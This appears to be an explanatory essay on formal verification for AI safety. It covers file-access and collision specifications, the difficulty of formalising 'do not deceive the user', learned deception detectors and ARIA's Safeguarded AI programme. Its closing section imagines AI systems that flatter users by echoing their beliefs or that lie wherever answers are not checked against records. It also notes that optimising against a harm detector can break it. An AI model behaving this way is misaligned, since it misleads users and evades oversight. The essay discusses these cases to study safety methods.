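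In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. He expanded on this in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a defence of the 2024 proposal. In his view, advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they argue that proofs are feasible, but about current or near-future AI in general when they argue that proofs are necessary.

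The answer therefore depends on the rule in question. The table compares three.

| | Read only project files | Do not hit anyone | Do not deceive the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition | Yes | Yes, for physical contact | No |
| Environment model | Nearly exact, because the file system is software | Good for the car, poor for other people | None that predicts what a user will believe |
| Outside the model | Other tools, stolen passwords, faulty hardware | Sensor errors, ice, unexpected behaviour | Omissions, tone, what the user already believes |
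| Benefit of cheaper proofs | Large | Moderate | Small, because there is no agreed statement to prove |
| Attainable proof | Every path and every state of the file system | Every movement within stated limits | A few checkable facts, such as account balances |

### A file-access rule

Suppose an agent may read only the files in the folder `/work`. A policy check that allows every path starting with `/work/` fails on `/work/../secrets/key.txt`, because ".." means "go up one folder". The specification therefore has to refer to the file that a path leads to:

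$$\forall p, F:\;\; \text{allow}(p, F) \Rightarrow \text{target}(p, F) \in \text{Work}$$

Here p is any text string, F is any state of the file system, and target(p, F) is the file reached after following every ".." and link. The specification and the definition of "target" would fit on a page or two, even if the agent is a model with billions of parameters, so the argument about ease of review clearly holds in this case.

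The model still has to include time, because another program could redirect a link after the check approves a path but before the agent opens the file. The engineer can prevent this by having the operating system check and open the file in a single step, which the proof can also cover.

Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. The formula may be easy to write, but it would still allow access to a thief with a stolen password, because the password is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues add that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware, and propose extending the proofs to the chips and sensors.

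The proof about file access is still useful despite both problems. The engineer can list which ways of reaching a file the proof covers, and guard against the others by different means.

### A collision rule

"The car never touches a person while it is moving" is also a short specification. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an engineer can specify safety for the whole car without formally defining what counts as recognising a pedestrian correctly. The hard part is the environment model. Dickson notes that, despite heavy investment, no driverless car comes with a formal guarantee that it won't crash.

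Ammann replies that the model can be a sound overapproximation rather than an exact description, meaning that it allows everything that could really happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. For example, a modeller may specify only that a temperature stays below 50. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, by giving the verifier a set of possible human behaviours and requiring safety for all of them.

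This makes the filter less permissive. Suppose the model lets a pedestrian move in any direction at up to 3 m/s. Someone standing 2 m to the side of the car's path could step into it in 0.7 seconds. If the pedestrian is 15 m ahead and the car is travelling at 10 m/s, the filter has to brake, because the exact braking rule from the earlier example requires 20 m. The car could therefore never drive past people on an ordinary pavement at 10 m/s (36 km/h), which drivers do all the time.

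An engineer could assume instead that pedestrians don't step out in front of a car that is so close. The filter would then be useful, but the assumption would sometimes be false. This is the difficulty behind Hatfield-Dodds's comment that it is "risible" to claim that sound models can be both feasible and informative. The comment is a fair objection to a proof that covers city streets, but it is too sweeping, because the same rule could work well on a fenced track with no pedestrians.

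A probability limit faces a related problem. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for a specification that covers n steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system meets the specification with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

At 100 steps per second, an hour of driving has 360,000 steps. With ε at one in a million, the formula guarantees safety for the hour with a probability of only about 70%. The actual probability could be much higher, because most errors in the model don't cause a crash. A 99.9% guarantee requires ε below about three in a billion. To support that bound on ε with 95% confidence, an engineer would need roughly 3,000 hours of representative driving without a single model error. The guarantee would then depend on road tests as well as the proof.

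Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. That helps, because a regulator can dispute a stated limit of 3 m/s. But a road test exposes the car to things nobody thought to put in the model, so an explicit model can't replace road testing.

### "Do not deceive the user"

Suppose a user asks an agent whether a payment went through. The bank received the request at 9:02 and rejected it at 9:03. Several definitions of deception seem reasonable but fail when applied to particular cases.

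| Candidate rule | Case that it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Every statement is true | "The bank received your request at 9:02" is true, but suggests that the payment succeeded |
| The agent never states what it believes to be false | The same statement passes |
| No message makes the user less confident of the truth | An honest forecast of a 20% chance of rain breaks the rule if it then rains |
| The agent causes no more harm than it would by doing nothing | An agent that hides the rejection by staying silent passes |

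Dickson makes the same point about genuine photographs, which can mislead when someone presents them out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with the rule about beliefs. A verifier would need a reliable way to find out what the AI believes, which is difficult for a neural network that nobody can interpret.

Tegmark and Omohundro include "never lies" among the requirements that a developer could impose and prove. In the 2024 paper, they and their co-authors accept that it is hard to formalise. The critics' case is stronger on this rule than on the other two.

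Overapproximation doesn't help much here. In another comment on Ammann's reply, a reader asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology. If the model allows every possible reaction, it will include a user who misunderstands any given message. Only an agent that never sends a message would pass, although its silence can also deceive.

### Partial and learned specifications

A designer can instead specify a small part of the rule. Ordinary code could copy the payment's status from the bank's records into the agent's reply, and a proof could show that the displayed status always matches the record. The rest of the reply might still mislead the user. A separate filter could cap the agent's transfers at £100 a day, which would limit the direct financial loss even if the agent deceived the user.

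The argument over DNA synthesis shows why the choice of specification matters. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating the whole human body for years. The leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A reader replied that the 2024 paper proposes something narrower, namely machines that provably can't make certain pathogens.

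Both descriptions of the paper are accurate. It mentions such machines, and in one of its longer examples an AI also has to verify that the risk from any given sequence stays below a limit. Dickson's objection is a serious problem only for the second proposal. In his comment, Omohundro favours a list of permitted sequences chosen by a biosafety board. A program can easily check whether a sequence is on the list, but the board has to make the difficult judgement about harm. The machine rejects every new sequence, including harmless ones, until the board approves it.

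A specification can also include a learned component, such as a neural network D that estimates how deceptive a message is. The verifier could then prove that

$$\forall m:\;\; \text{allow}(m) \Rightarrow D(m) < 0.01$$

This proof is easy because the filter only has to run D and compare the result with 0.01, but the proof doesn't show that D recognises deception. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a system optimises against it. They also note that most kinds of data on human preferences, even in unlimited quantities, fit several different reward functions. A learned detector may still be worth using, but evidence that it works has to come from tests.

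The survey by Dantas and colleagues suggests that narrow proofs are also the practical limit for language-model agents currently. They found no system with formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. Runtime monitors, the most mature method, provided guarantees only for single steps or short sequences.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a large practical test of these ideas through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, which began in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work behind a verified "gatekeeper", and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only in this way.

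Dalrymple, then the programme's director, later cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper, and the programme moved the money into tools for modelling and proof. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

His successor, Ammann, gives a second reason in the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely in the near term. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. She cites an earlier American project in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including attacks on a helicopter with people on board. ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software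 with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will attack each system.

This brings the programme closer to the file-access rule than to the rule about deception. ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, not the critics' objections. The programme still aims to extend its methods to power grids, medical devices and other physical systems. Some readers of Ammann's 2025 reply questioned whether better software security counts as AI safety. Others answered that it does, because someone who steals a powerful model can use it without its developer's safeguards.

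In the thesis, Ammann also considers how a proof might contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A regulator who receives a proof from a company needs good reason to believe that it is about the system being assessed. Ammann expects that, as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to audit those most carefully.

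### The loop without a verifier

Researchers also use the counterexample loop informally, to examine proposals for making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The problem has the same two quantifiers as program synthesis:

$$\exists\, \text{proposal}\;\; \forall\, \text{plausible worlds}:\;\; \text{the proposal is safe in that world}$$

One person plays the learner and suggests a training method, and others play the verifier by imagining worlds in which the method would fail.

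Suppose someone proposes rewarding an AI for answers that users rate as honest. A critic imagines an AI that learns to tell users what they already believe. The proposer adds raters who check each answer against records. The critic then imagines an AI that is truthful about anything in the records and lies about everything else.

This process can reveal serious flaws long before anyone can write a specification. But no solver can search every plausible world, and people may disagree about which worlds are plausible. The process stops when nobody can think of another failure, which doesn't prove that none exists.
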